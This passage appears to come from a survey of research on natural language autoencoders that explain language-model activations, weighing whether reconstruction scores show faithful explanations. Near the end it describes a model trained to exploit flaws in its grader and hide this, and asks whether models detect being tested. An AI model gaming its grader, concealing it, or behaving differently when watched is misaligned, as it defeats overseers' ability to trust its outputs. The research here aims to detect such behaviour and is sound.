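| Summary of tokens from the J-lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Passages found by searching a corpus | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Labelled texts about the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The J-lens returns a list of tokens, as the logit lens does, and it did worse than the two trained methods. Those two were about equal. The row for the steered model shows how well the vector's purpose can be guessed from what the model writes when the vector is added, a baseline missing from InSPEcT's evaluation. The trained methods beat this baseline on concepts but not on behaviours, so reading a behaviour vector apparently adds nothing for someone who can run the steered model.

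Offering ten options can also make the task easy. A text about warfare is enough to pick "war" from a list of otherwise unrelated topics, even if every detail in the text is wrong. A correct choice is stronger evidence of an accurate text when the other nine options are similar to the right one.

The examples have two advantages over explanations. The first is fluency. De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't penalize unusual style, yet their examples were slightly more predictable to another language model than the ordinary passages whose activations they imitated. Explanations from the autoencoder were far less fluent. The examples are probably fluent because the activations they had to match came from natural text, and natural text is a good way to produce them. The second advantage is that the model scoring the examples is frozen, so it can't learn a private code.

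The other advantage is that anyone with access to the model can check an example by running the model on it and comparing the activations. De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the right interpretation, because a reader still has to work out what the examples have in common. The examples also show what activates a direction, but the user of a steering vector needs to know what adding it does.

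In a harder test, Bazzani and Mossing (2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*) added vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B at layer 12, at various strengths, and had the verbaliser explain an activation that contained both the concept and the text being processed. The autoencoder was trained on layer 24, but it named the concept more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once also detected the vectors more often.

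They then tried to reduce false claims by using a language model, for the last 50 steps of training, to reward claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalise verifiably false ones. Claims about the text became much more accurate, but the explanations named fewer of the added concepts. Perhaps the training made the verbaliser keep to what a text is likely to contain, and the added concepts weren't in the text. For inspection, the loss outweighs the gain, because an inspector is looking for things in the model that the text does not reveal.

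### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good copy is no evidence that an explanation is true. Their argument has four premises:

1. An explanation is faithful if the role it gives an activation is the role that the activation actually plays in producing the output.
2. The test that an explanation has to pass is whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
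3. To pass, a text only has to identify the activation, that is, to lead the reconstructor to the right vector.
4. A text can identify an activation and be silent or wrong about what it does.

Passing the test therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Their example is an explanation with two clauses. The identifying clause picks out a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the characterising clause interprets that state as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the identifying clause is enough to rebuild the activation, someone could delete the characterising clause, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would stay the same. If the wording of the characterising clause does affect the rebuilt activation, the clause raises the score whenever it moves that activation closer to the original,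 whether or not the clause is true.

The last premise is the most open to dispute. A false text can identify an activation, but the reconstructor learned from texts that were mostly about the right subject, so false claims might usually make the copy worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this. When they deleted single claims from explanations, losing a true claim damaged the copy more than losing a false one, though the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same experiment fits their account, because false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measures closeness of subject. All of the deleted claims also concerned the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it.

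Denamganaï more directly tested the difference between identifying an activation and describing it, by comparing how closely the reconstructor could copy the activation from different explanations. The activation's own explanation produced a closer copy than explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. A harder test compared the original explanation with a version that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original produced the closer copy only 60.2% of the time, which can't be distinguished from chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.

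However, Denamganaï assumed that the original claim was true, and explanations contain many false claims. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a historical source that wasn't in the text. If the original claim was false, changing it replaces one falsehood with another, and there is no reason to expect the original to give a better reconstruction. The result therefore mixes two problems, a reconstructor that overlooks details and a verbaliser that invents them.

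Dingeto's test doesn't depend on this assumption, because it measures only whether the copy gets worse when one specific claim is reversed. Of 1,517 claims from a released autoencoder, about 2% made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be only about 7%. The copies were good, so they must depend mostly on the general subject. Dingeto's explanation is that many details are not in the activation, so the verbaliser can make them up.

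Bazzani and Mossing found that the score can improve while the explanations become less useful. All their tests improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the copies kept getting better, but the explanations became worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book had been written.

The explanations can still be informative. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from explanations of a few of its own activations than from the essays. But facts about how the model would behave seem harder to obtain than facts about the essay, such as its writer's native language. Bazzani and Mossing cite an earlier finding that autoencoders gave no advantage over the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt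 would change the model's behaviour.

### What the edits can settle

The experiments with edited text are the obvious reply to Šekrst and Geld. If "rewarded" were just a label for locating a vector, changing it to "penalised" shouldn't change which numbers the model picks. Vitenko's edits go further. They changed a prediction about what the model would do next, and the model's behaviour shifted towards the new prediction, though only in a minority of cases.

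Šekrst and Geld accept these results but conclude only that the new word leads the reconstructor to a different vector, which affects the model. The results don't show whether the original activation was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since steering would work in each case. They also point out that the evidence comes from steering the model and watching its output. The score would have been just as high for a wrong word that led to the same vector.

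An edit tests what the reconstructor has learned about words, but its success is only weak evidence that the verbaliser's original words were correct. Even if the verbaliser had invented the plan to end on "rabbit", changing "rabbit" to "mouse" would still yield a vector that points towards mice, and that vector might change the rhyme. A useful control would be to insert the same edit into the explanation of an activation where the model has no such plan. If the edit steered equally well there, its success would not be evidence for the plan.

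Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore looked for and found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The explanation was useful here because they could check it against the training data.

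Šekrst and Geld's strongest objection is that such checks are missing where people most want to use the method, for instance to find out whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that explanations mention testing more often in tests than in ordinary use, and that making the tests more realistic reduced these mentions. Something in the model therefore distinguishes the two situations, but it could be either a belief about being tested or a response to artificial-sounding prompts.

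A model trained to hide something offers a better check, because the answer is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that grades its answers, and to hide that it does this. Using explanations, automated investigators could discover the cause of its behaviour without seeing the training data. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same altered model, so it may have drawn on information about those flaws in its own weights instead of reading it from the activations.

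For everyday use, Šekrst and Geld propose printing identifying and characterising claims in separate fields, together with the error rate on claims that people can check. They would treat characterising claims as hypotheses until they pass a test, with stricter requirements where a mistake would be serious. The reconstructor allows an easy first test, in which someone edits one characterising clause and rebuilds the activation. If the vector hardly changes, the score was not evidence for that clause. If it does change, the tester steers the model with the difference and checks whether the behaviour changes as the clause predicts.
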